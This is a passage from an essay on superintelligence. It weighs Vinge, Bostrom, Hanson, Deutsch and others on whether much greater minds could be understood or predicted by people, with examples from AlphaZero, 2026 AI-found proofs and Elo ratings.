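The comparison in the first step is a little unfair to the dog, because human insight took thousands of generations of people who taught one another. A prehistoric hunter who spent a thousand years alone might not have discovered prime numbers either. There is still a real difference, because the hunter's children could have learned about prime numbers from a teacher, while no dog has learned arithmetic in thousands of years of living with people.

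The third step is the weak one. The gap between dogs and people is no evidence of another such gap above people. A child who can count only to three cannot reach ten, but once the child understands how to go on, only time limits how high they can count. If general language and reasoning are like that, people may already have crossed the last gap of this kind.

Vinge could reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species to build a civilisation had also reached the upper limit of intelligence. Evolution would be more likely to produce a species only just intelligent enough to build one. Bostrom suggests that people have made slow progress on the great problems of philosophy because the human brain is badly suited to them, and he compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Progress may be slow for other reasons, such as some of the questions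 having no answer. The reply still makes the third step plausible, but doesn't establish it.

Vinge added in an aside that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. So by a better kind of mind he meant one organised differently, and he did not think that dogs and people were made of different material.

Alexander Chislenko, another 1998 commenter, made a similar point about software. He thought that if programmers can model a small insect's intelligence today, and in forty years have a million times more memory and processing speed, they will have "a lot of very fast insects". To get anything better, they would need better design methods. Slow humans would have to invent these, or programs would have to evolve them by trial and error, which is impractical when each trial takes a long time or a failure could wreck a nuclear power station.

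He was right about a fixed program, which only runs faster on a faster computer. But a program that learns can use the extra power to train a bigger network on more data, and that network may have abilities the smaller one lacked. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, have predicted such gains very well, at least over a limited range. People had to invent the learning methods, as Chislenko would have expected, but they did not have to design each new ability.

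More accepted that weak superintelligence would probably follow easily from human-level AI, but he doubted that strong superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it, so he saw no reason to expect machines of the same level to do better. He thought that faster thinking would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

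This is a good reason not to take the strong form for granted, but the failure so far is weak evidence. Cognitive scientists have been working for about seventy years, and a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do seventy years of thinking in 37 minutes. They also can't freely alter the brains they study. Bostrom observes that a researcher could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain and see what happened.

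### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but several powers of ten faster, so it corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general fields. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", which is close to Vinge's strong form.

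Bostrom illustrates the collective form with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with a million times our population and the same communication technology. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He expects new ideas to appear there very quickly.

Readers disputed this in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book. One participant had compared several lists of important advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the extra scientists seemed to have added nothing. The participant blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what scientists publish. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy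 discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires, while later ones needed several flawless layers stacked precisely.

The figures rest on a forum post, which is weak evidence, but the two explanations have different consequences. If organisation is the problem, MegaEarth would waste most of its Einsteins, while one very fast mind would have no colleagues to keep up with. If discoveries get harder, progress would slow for fast minds too.

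The collective form may not be a separate kind of superiority. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast mind could do nearly anything a comparable group could by taking up the parts of a task one after another and trying different approaches at different times, and that it would lose less time to communication. But a group can't always match a fast mind. Ten people can't find one fact on the internet ten times faster than one person, for example, while a mind running ten times faster can.

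Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can eventually do by building something else. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the other two. Humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually create any of them, though each of the three would get there much sooner. Their direct reach differs, since a speed superintelligence is best at long chains of steps that must be done in order, and a collective one is best at work that divides into parts. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense". His example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone and which an office building full of hack writers would probably not have equaled.

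### What quality adds

Bostrom's main argument for quality starts from human abilities that other animals lack or barely have, such as complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. He argues that speed and numbers don't explain the difference. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people, and ants live in large, orderly societies. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many abilities that chimpanzees and dolphins don't develop even with intensive training. Much of the difference must lie in how the human brain is built.

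He admits in a note that even an isolated band may speak a language and use tools that a much larger population developed. This weakens the argument, since some of what looks like individual ability may come from the combined work of earlier people. But a chimpanzee raised among people has access to the same language and tools and can't make much use of them.

Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. Their general intelligence doesn't make up for the missing circuits. There may therefore be talents that no human has the circuits for. Seeing a room full of objects takes a massive amount of computation, but we do it without effort because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A mind with similar machinery for programming might spot an error in a million lines of code as easily as we recognise a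 friend in a crowd.

One objection is that a quality superintelligence may differ from a human mind only in speed. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any algorithm by hand, including whatever program the superintelligence runs. In that sense, the person and the machine can compute the same things.

Bostrom accepts the mathematics but replies that practical limits matter more. If the better mind needs 10^18 simple steps to reach a conclusion, a person doing one step a second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Someone a million times faster would still need about 32,000 years, and might finish without knowing what the steps meant.

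Better methods can also achieve things that a higher speed can't in practice. If a mind plans by trying every combination of yes-or-no decisions, each extra decision doubles the work, so a millionfold increase in speed allows only about 20 more decisions in the same time. A mind that found a way to avoid trying every combination might handle thousands. This is a difference in quality, though it need not last, since people can often learn a method they would never have invented.

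A larger working memory might be harder to make up for. According to Bostrom, people can hold only four or five items in mind at once. They struggle to learn a category defined by a logical rule with just three or four conditions, such as "red and square, or blue and not large". A mind that could hold five hundred items might immediately see relationships that we would have to work through on paper. This difference in quantity could feel to us like a difference in kind.

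We can test whether a machine's mind is better than a person's, or only faster, by giving the person more time. If the person does as well with ten times as long, the machine was only faster. If a lifetime isn't enough, the machine has something more than a modest lead in speed. The test works best for emulations. Bostrom notes that the distinction is blurred for other AI systems. A chess program that runs ten times faster, for example, can look further ahead, so it plays better moves.

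Vinge came to think that the self-aware part of a better mind might not seem very different from ours. In his 1998 replies, he described a creature whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person but had extraordinarily good "intuition". Beneath its awareness, a huge number of simpler processes working together would sift and connect information. Our own minds work a little like this, since we often can't say where an idea came from. You might be able to follow such a creature's reasons for choosing between two ideas without knowing how it came up with either.

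### A speed explosion from inside and outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked how a great increase in speed would look to the minds that were sped up. He imagined intelligent beings in a simulated world. If engineers double the computer's speed, the inhabitants think twice as fast, but their clocks also run twice as fast and their sun rises twice as often. They notice no change, because they have as many thoughts between breakfast and lunch as before.

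The simulation's inhabitants could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. After twenty doublings, one outside second would last about twelve days for them. Hutter compares this to a fall into a black hole, with the effect reversed. Outside observers see a falling astronaut slow down, but they would see the inhabitants speed up.

After those twenty doublings, the inhabitants would produce a year's worth of books every 30 seconds. An outside reader might understand any one of the books but could never catch up with the rest. Hutter argues that outsiders would eventually be unable to recognise any further explosion and that the individuals inside would never experience one, so an intelligence explosion might be unobservable.

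That conclusion requires everything in the inhabitants' world to speed up together. If they depended on a chip factory outside, they would notice that each delivery seemed to take longer than the last. Genewein and colleagues mention such a dependence in Hutter's scenario, since the inhabitants would want ever more computing power from the physical world. The analysis also covers only speed, and someone who woke up able to hold five hundred items in mind would certainly notice the change. So Hutter shows how weak superhumanity could make a society impossible for outsiders to follow, even if humans could understand every thought in it.

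### What digital minds could do

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

| Advantage | What it allows | Whether people have it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Yes, but far slower |
| Internal processing speed | More thinking in the same time | Yes, but far slower |
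| Working memory and memorisation | Memorising large parts of the internet | Yes, but far less |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | No |
| Lossless replication | Copying, pausing and restoring a mind with all its memories | No |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Replaying what another copy went through, or pooling what many copies learned | Only roughly, through language and teaching |

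Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically combine their records, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. Together they would gain about 114,000 years of experience every hour. He adds that this needs a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching is sometimes a poor substitute for doing. A copy that replays another's drive can see that the car braked and stopped safely, but not what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

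Digital minds would have drawbacks too. For one, analog hardware could in principle use less energy. The report also describes an argument by N. Lawrence that the slowness of human communication is partly an advantage. Because we can take in and pass on so little, we have to summarise, which forces us to form deep models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange everything may never need to form such models, or may form quite different concepts. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our concepts, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is enough.

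### Minds that merge, split and change size

Vinge anticipated several of these features in 1993. He asked what would happen when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He considered these abilities, along with communication far faster than speech, essential to strong superhumanity.

Copying appears on both lists. The 2026 report's closest equivalent to merging is a technique for nearly identical networks. Each copy works out how its own experience should change its internal settings, and all the copies then adopt the average change. The closest equivalent to changing size is starting thousands of copies when there is a lot of work and halting them afterwards. Vinge imagined a more radical change, in which the boundaries of a self would shift. He suggested that people might one day distinguish self from others by how much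 information passes between them. He also thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds. If one copy steals something and then merges with a thousand innocent ones, it is hard to say whom to punish.

A mind with faster input, faster thought and a bigger memory differs from a human mind in degree, since people already take in information, think and remember. No person can copy their mind, move it to new hardware or merge it with another, so these abilities are differences in kind. They change the kind of life a mind leads, but they don't by themselves make its thoughts better. If a competent accountant were copied a million times, for example, none of the copies would be a better accountant than the original. Vinge was therefore too quick to treat copying as a mark of strong superhumanity, though a society of such minds would certainly be strange.

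Merging has a better claim, because some discoveries depend on one mind knowing two things at once. Suppose a thousand specialists in different fields merged into one mind that kept all their knowledge. It could notice connections that no team of separate people would find, and Edelson's law is about this kind of undone work piling up. A very fast human could study a thousand fields for five years each in less than two days of outside time, but would probably forget the early ones before reaching the last. A fast human with a large enough memory might do as well as the merged mind. So at least part of what Vinge called strong superhumanity could come from speed and memory together.

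The talents that no human has are more likely to be a difference in kind, but they are the hardest to describe. Bostrom admits that he can't specify all the problems that only a better kind of mind could solve. He suggests that few people have tried to list them, and that the human brain may be unable even to form an idea of some of them.

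## Whether people could understand a much greater mind

To argue that people could not understand a much greater mind, Vinge usually compared them to goldfish. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed, he imagined using a time machine to bring Mark Twain into the twenty-first century. Twain has never heard of a computer, but Vinge thought that if someone explained our world to him, he would catch up in a day or two. No explanation of our world would mean anything to a goldfish.

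Twain lacks only information, which a goldfish couldn't use even if it had it. In 1998 Vinge wrote that the "innate flexibility" of the human mind could accommodate past changes in technology. He thought the arrival of greater minds would very likely exceed that flexibility and put ordinary people in the goldfish's position.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. A goldfish doesn't understand a snail or another goldfish either, so its failure to understand people tells us little about how much smarter people are.

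Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems and restricted ones. A traffic light can send only a few messages, but a speaker of English can describe something nobody has described before. He thought that once a mind is general in this sense, its ability to understand another mind depends mostly on how much it knows about minds. The best account of some future mind might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't learn or even invent them. His example was quantum computing, which people had come to understand well after only a few years of serious work.

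Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he granted that future minds might think in radically different ways. But Vinge still held to the comparison in a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the singularity, and that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon.

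Hanson's objection refutes the goldfish comparison as an argument that people could understand nothing of a greater mind. It gives weaker support to the claim that people could follow such a mind's work in detail. Vinge took him to be claiming that a human-level creature could understand higher levels "at least in some general way", perhaps slowly. Many people have this general kind of understanding of how a nuclear reactor works, but few could design one.

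### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, makes a much bolder claim. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Together with his later interviews, the argument runs roughly as follows:

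1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. Anything another mind does when it thinks, a computer could do by running some program.
4. Therefore a human brain could run any other mind's program, given enough time and memory (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. People can go on creating explanations without limit, and can explain anything that can be explained at all.
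6. Therefore other minds can exceed people only in speed and memory (from 4 and 5).
7. People can increase their own speed and memory with the same technology that any other mind uses.
8. Therefore people can come to understand whatever any other mind understands (from 6 and 7).

The first premise is a standard result of computer science, and it is the reason one laptop can run both a chess program and a tax program. It assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. One critic in the online discussion objected, "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." Another participant replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it, as they do with paper.

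The second premise is true in the sense that a person can follow any list of exact steps. But following the steps of a mind's program is different from thinking as that mind does. A laptop can imitate an old games console and play its games, but this doesn't improve the laptop's word processor. Likewise, a person who worked through a greater mind's program by hand might gain none of that mind's abilities.

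In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch went further and guessed that even an ape's brain could hold a human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If he is right, brain hardware doesn't explain why people understand quantum theory and apes don't. But if we count what a brain could understand after such changes, an ape "could" understand quantum theory too, so we learn little about what people can understand as they are.

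The third premise is plausible if the brain works by ordinary physical processes. Deutsch argues that any specialised part of the brain, even one needed for love or mathematical insight, affects the rest through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. Penrose would disagree, because he thinks human understanding goes beyond computation. But if he is right, a digital superintelligence might be unable to understand people.

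### Whether explanation has no limit

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which Deutsch defends with a dilemma. If Rees meant that our brains are too slow or too small, Deutsch replies that we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. If Rees meant that we would fail even with such help, Deutsch considers this the same as saying that the world is not explicable, and "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He sees it as no better than explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone.

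The second half of this dilemma does not follow. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and a theory could likewise be beyond people and still be a good explanation for a mind that could grasp it. Deutsch is right that "no human could ever understand this" explains nothing and gives researchers an excuse to stop. The claim is therefore a bad working assumption, but it could still be true.

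Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees don't create explanations, while people acquired a completely general ability to do so in a single jump. In the book he presents parts of this view as a guess and a tentative assumption. Patel challenged the jump with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and leaps at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do it. This looks like a theory followed by a test. If a cat can be a little creative, human creativity may also have limits, though much wider ones. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, like the one that lets a wolf run through a forest it has never seen. He added that neither animal can tell a story.

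Patel also cited a survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for those with serious brain defects. He attributed their difficulty to culture and interests, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that brains differ in ways that affect learning. Deutsch thought some unmeasured feature of how adults treat children might explain the similarity.

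That dispute is about differences among people, and Vinge could be wrong even if only the best specialists understood a greater mind. But even if Deutsch is right that everyone could learn quantum computing, few people ever do. People may therefore be able to understand a subject that hardly anyone ever will.

The best evidence for the fifth premise is the success of science. In an interview with Harris (2016), *Surviving the Cosmos*, Deutsch said that the reach of human knowledge is unlimited. But science's record would look much the same if there were theories that people can't form. As a participant in the online discussion pointed out, if there is something that humans can't think of, no human will think of it. We would notice only that some problems stayed confusing, as some always have.

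### From computing to understanding

A person who could carry out every step of a greater mind's reasoning might still not understand it. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, this person sends out sensible replies without understanding a word. Many philosophers reply that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Even if it does, the person inside still doesn't understand the messages.

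*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* includes a closer example. One participant said they could probably have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, in kindergarten, but without knowing why they were doing it or how it related to anything else. If they had forgotten a rule, they couldn't have worked it out again.

People can also understand a result that they can't compute. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could write out its value for the inputs 5 and 5 in ordinary digits, even with all the matter in the observable universe. But people can tell that the value is odd, because it is three less than a power of two. Understanding seems to consist largely of knowing facts like this, why they are true, and what else follows from them.

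Deutsch would accept much of this. He told Harris that a scientific theory's testable predictions are a very small part of what it tells us about the world, so someone who could calculate every prediction might miss most of the theory. He therefore needs the fifth premise as well as the fourth. The mathematics of computation supports the fourth premise, but not the claim that people can explain everything.

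### What time and memory rule out

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, practical limits can still prevent understanding. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do 10^15 of them. A single chip of the kind used to train AI can do that many in about a second, so people can easily get the answer. But how much they understand of the computation depends on whether someone can find a much shorter account of it.

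Often someone can find a short method that replaces a long calculation. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions, but you can also pair the first number with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. This gives 500,000 pairs that each add up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. The short method also shows why the total is what it is.

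Some mathematical results have no known short explanation. Suppose you want to color every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, are all the same color. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that you can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take a person about 380,000 years to read at 1,000 characters a minute. Mathematicians understand the question and the search method, but nobody can give a reason for 7,825 that is short enough for a person to grasp. If many of a greater mind's discoveries were like this, people could use them without ever learning why they were true.

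Deutsch accepts that some problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last. One example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, if the list is long enough. But he argues that such limits apply to every mind, and that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This is his seventh premise, and Patel doubted that expanding a brain would be easy.

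If people could use computers to amplify their own intelligence, Deutsch and Vinge would disagree less than they seem to. Vinge told Lightspeed that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but not to people who had amplified their intelligence in this way. A friend of his in robotics had said that the world is not unintelligible if you are "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", which the friend intended to do.

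Whether this would count as people understanding greater minds depends on who those riders are. Vinge compared them to an adult and the fertilised egg the adult grew from. He was sure he understood his own egg as well as it had ever understood itself, and he bet it didn't understand him very well. An enlarged person might understand everything yet be unable to explain it to someone who stayed behind. Vinge's claim is about those who stay behind, and Deutsch's argument doesn't show that they would understand.

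### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers think there are things people could never understand, however much time they had. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of that theory. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't. Similarly, a theory that people can't understand could still be true, and even simple for a different kind of mind.

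McGinn's main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. We know our own experiences by introspection, but we can't learn about neurons that way. We learn about neurons by observing brains, and we never observe an experience when we do. He argued that we would not get the concept that connects the two from introspection, from observing brains, or from any theory built up from what we observe. He thought the connection was entirely natural, so Deutsch's charge of appealing to the supernatural doesn't apply to him.

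The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes "problems", which people have the means to solve, from "mysteries", which may be beyond them. He argues that the same inborn structure that gives a mind its abilities also limits them. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Children learn a language quickly because their brains are ready for languages of a certain kind, so they might be unable to learn one of a very different kind. He expects the ability to form scientific theories to be limited in a similar way.

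The argument makes limits likely in any evolved mind, but it doesn't show where they are. A limited set of parts can have unlimited uses. English has 26 letters but no longest sentence, and Chomsky himself did much to draw attention to this feature of language. Hanson and Deutsch can say that people evolved a few specific abilities that are general in combination. Chomsky can reply that a system may produce infinitely many thoughts and still leave some out, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but 7 isn't one of them.

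In *The End of Science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis answer pessimists who think some things are beyond human understanding. They distinguish between representing something accurately in science and grasping it intuitively. Physicists can describe a ten-dimensional space exactly and calculate distances in it, though none of them can picture it. Boudry and his colleagues argue that pessimists often infer from the lack of an intuitive grasp, which is common, that we lack any adequate theory, which is much harder to establish.

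They also argue that writing, mathematical notation, instruments, computers and collaboration let people work out things that an unaided brain could not, and that people can combine these aids in endless new ways. A physicist without algebra, for example, could not understand quantum theory. So they put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of such aids could ever bring people closer to a solution.

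Nobody could meet that burden, so failing to meet it is weak evidence that people have no limits. An endless supply of combinations also doesn't guarantee that one of them will work, just as the endless even numbers don't include 7. The tools raise a further problem when one of them is a greater mind. A biologist interprets what a microscope shows. If a machine also does the interpreting and supplies the conclusion, the person and machine together may have an excellent theory that the person doesn't understand.

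The distinction between representation and intuition fits Vinge's modest claim well. People might have correct theories about the inventions of greater minds and be able to use them, but have a much weaker intuitive grasp of them than of a steam engine. Progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable", as Vinge put it in 1998, but not beyond human understanding. Quantum theory is already a little like this, so the change may have started long before any greater mind existed.

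### A superhuman with good intuition

In 1998 Vinge described a creature with extraordinary "intuition" that would be much easier to understand than the goldfish comparison suggests. He based it on Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the idea that many simple agents together produce thought. The creature's agents would form a far more complicated society than ours, and a single agent at the top would make decisions based on what the others passed up to it. Vinge found it amusing that creativity, which people often say machines lack, is among the things our own minds do without our awareness.

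In this model, if the top agent is no deeper than a person, the lower agents must put their results into a form that a mind of that depth can use. A human expert could then perhaps use them too. People would still have little idea where the results came from, but that is already true of results from human geniuses. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down thousands of formulas, many without proofs, and said that a goddess gave them to him in dreams. Other mathematicians later proved most of them.

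The comparison holds only if the agent at the top works with ideas that people could learn. It might depend on a memory full of concepts that nobody else has, and an outsider would then need decades to understand a message it finds simple. Vinge offered the model only as one possibility. His later "Digital Gaia" scenario, in which the world's small embedded processors wake up together, has no obvious agent at the top. He told Lightspeed that it was the most alien possibility, something like reality itself waking up.

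### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Systems that outperform people at one task offer a small test of whether people can learn from a better mind. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have developed ideas that people had missed. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025).

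The researchers searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning another AI program could learn it from examples, and new, meaning it contained information missing from human games. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept.

Four leading grandmasters took part. Each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored better on the new positions than on the first set. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

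The result is weak evidence that the best human players can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge. Four players are too few to rule out luck. If each had an even chance of doing better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one trial out of 16. Practice with this kind of puzzle might also have helped. And Schut and colleagues had deliberately removed concepts that were hard to teach, which may have included the most alien ones, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

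### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives a better test, since a proof has to contain every step. In 2026 AI systems proved results that human experts had failed to prove for years. Genewein and colleagues mention several, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Its proof means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI research system that found the proof on the third day of a run.

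Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, checked the proof. This makes an error extremely unlikely, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the argument. A simpler theorem shows the difference between checking and understanding. The first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). You can check this with algebra, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². You can also picture a square of n rows of n dots and add an L-shaped border along two sides, which takes 2n + 1 dots and makes the next square. Both arguments are correct, but most people feel they know why the theorem is true only after they see the dots.

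Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, which is more than checking it. Specialists could therefore understand the idea once they saw it, though they had failed to find it for years.

Matrix multiplication provides a stricter test of understanding. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and the usual way to multiply two of them takes about n³ operations. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI had published a method in October that takes about n^2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, the method would reduce a trillion operations to about a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large in practice. Maier also reported that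 outside researchers had since proved the result again themselves. People can agree with every line of an argument without understanding why it works, but they can hardly rebuild it that way. By Maier's account, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in November that no other method can have a lower exponent.

People also caught up quickly with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They probably had to understand the original well to simplify it.

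These cases suggest that people can still follow a machine's work when it goes beyond what they could do alone. They fit Hanson's view better than the goldfish comparison, because people were able to simplify a machine's proof. But they are much weaker evidence about a mind far above ours. The systems that found these proofs learned from human mathematics, worked on questions people had asked, and used notation people had invented. A much greater mind might ask its own questions and develop thousands of new concepts before reaching the first result it found interesting.

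A much greater mind may produce too much work for people to study before it produces work too difficult for them to understand. Genewein and colleagues describe AI generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and porting 500,000 lines of software to another programming language in under two weeks. A specialist who needed a month to understand each manuscript would take 25 years to get through 300 of them. Someone reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read the software once. Mathematicians can share the reading, but they will probably study the few results they care about most and take the rest on trust.

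A greater mind might also be a much better teacher than any we have had. It could work out exactly what a student had misunderstood and try a thousand explanations before choosing one. Its teaching would help people only as far as their abilities allowed, and a simplified account might make them think they understood more than they did. One way to check their understanding is to ask them to use the idea on a new problem, as the chess study did. If the best specialists kept failing such tests after decades with a patient and honest machine teacher, that would be good evidence for Vinge's view, although Deutsch could still say that they needed more time or memory.

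## Whether people could predict a much greater mind

Prediction often doesn't require understanding. A dog doesn't know what an office is, but it may be waiting at the door when its owner gets home from one. Conversely, meteorologists understand the atmosphere very well but can't say whether it will rain a month from now. So even if a much greater mind were beyond human understanding, people might still be able to predict much of what it would do.

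Vinge encountered the problem as a young writer when he tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, quotes his account of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that once greater minds are created, extrapolation breaks down and people must apply new models. This conclusion allows that some new model could work, which the claim that greater minds are unknowable rules out.

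### The argument from Deep Blue

The usual argument for the claim starts from the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Yudkowsky gave it as the strong claim of the school he traced to Vinge, and it has roughly these steps:

1. If you could predict every move Deep Blue will make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself.
2. You can't play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Therefore you can't predict every move Deep Blue will make (from 1 and 2).
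4. The same is true of any mind that is smarter than you.
5. Once such minds exist, the future depends on what they do.
6. Therefore you can't predict the future once such minds exist (from 4 and 5).

The first three steps are sound for chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the general idea to domains too complicated for perfect play, since anyone can learn the best moves at noughts and crosses. The steps also apply only to people without a copy of the program. As a reader of that article pointed out, someone with a copy could predict every move by working through the program by hand. This exception is of little use with a superintelligence, because running a copy to predict what it will do means running a superintelligence.

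The third step is also quite modest, since you might still predict many moves even if you can't predict every one. For example, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when only one legal move gets it out of check.

The sixth step of the argument doesn't follow from the fifth. Even if the future depends on what a greater mind does, some features of the future may not. For example, nobody can predict the path of a ball kicked off the top of a steep hill, but it will almost certainly end up at the bottom.

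### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 1,000 points the exponent is −2.5, and the expected score is about 0.997. Over 100 games the stronger player would drop about nine points in the first case and a third of a point in the second.

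The formula contains nothing about chess, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it to forecast a match. A weaker player who uses it still won't know which moves are coming. Even if that player could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, which would be very good, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game would be about one in a trillion, although the stronger player would be almost certain to win from the start.

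A bigger lead in skill tends to make a player's moves harder to guess and the result easier to predict. Today's chess engines are so far ahead of people that nobody would bet on the human. Deep Blue is a weaker example because it won in 1997 by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. The Elo formula gives that score for a lead of about 58 points, which is far too small for confidence about who will win a six-game match. If other contests work the same way, the result would be harder to predict against a mind slightly smarter than ours than against one vastly smarter.

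Ratings come from past games, though, and the first superintelligence would have no track record in most of what it did. Ratings also describe typical play, so from them alone, Kellin Pelrine's run of wins against KataGo would have looked nearly impossible.

### Vingean uncertainty

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of a mind's actions, but more sure of their outcome, because the mind is smarter than you. Its article illustrates this with a thought experiment about the chess computer Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate the probability of each legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for any single move are the same for both machines, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue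 to lose.

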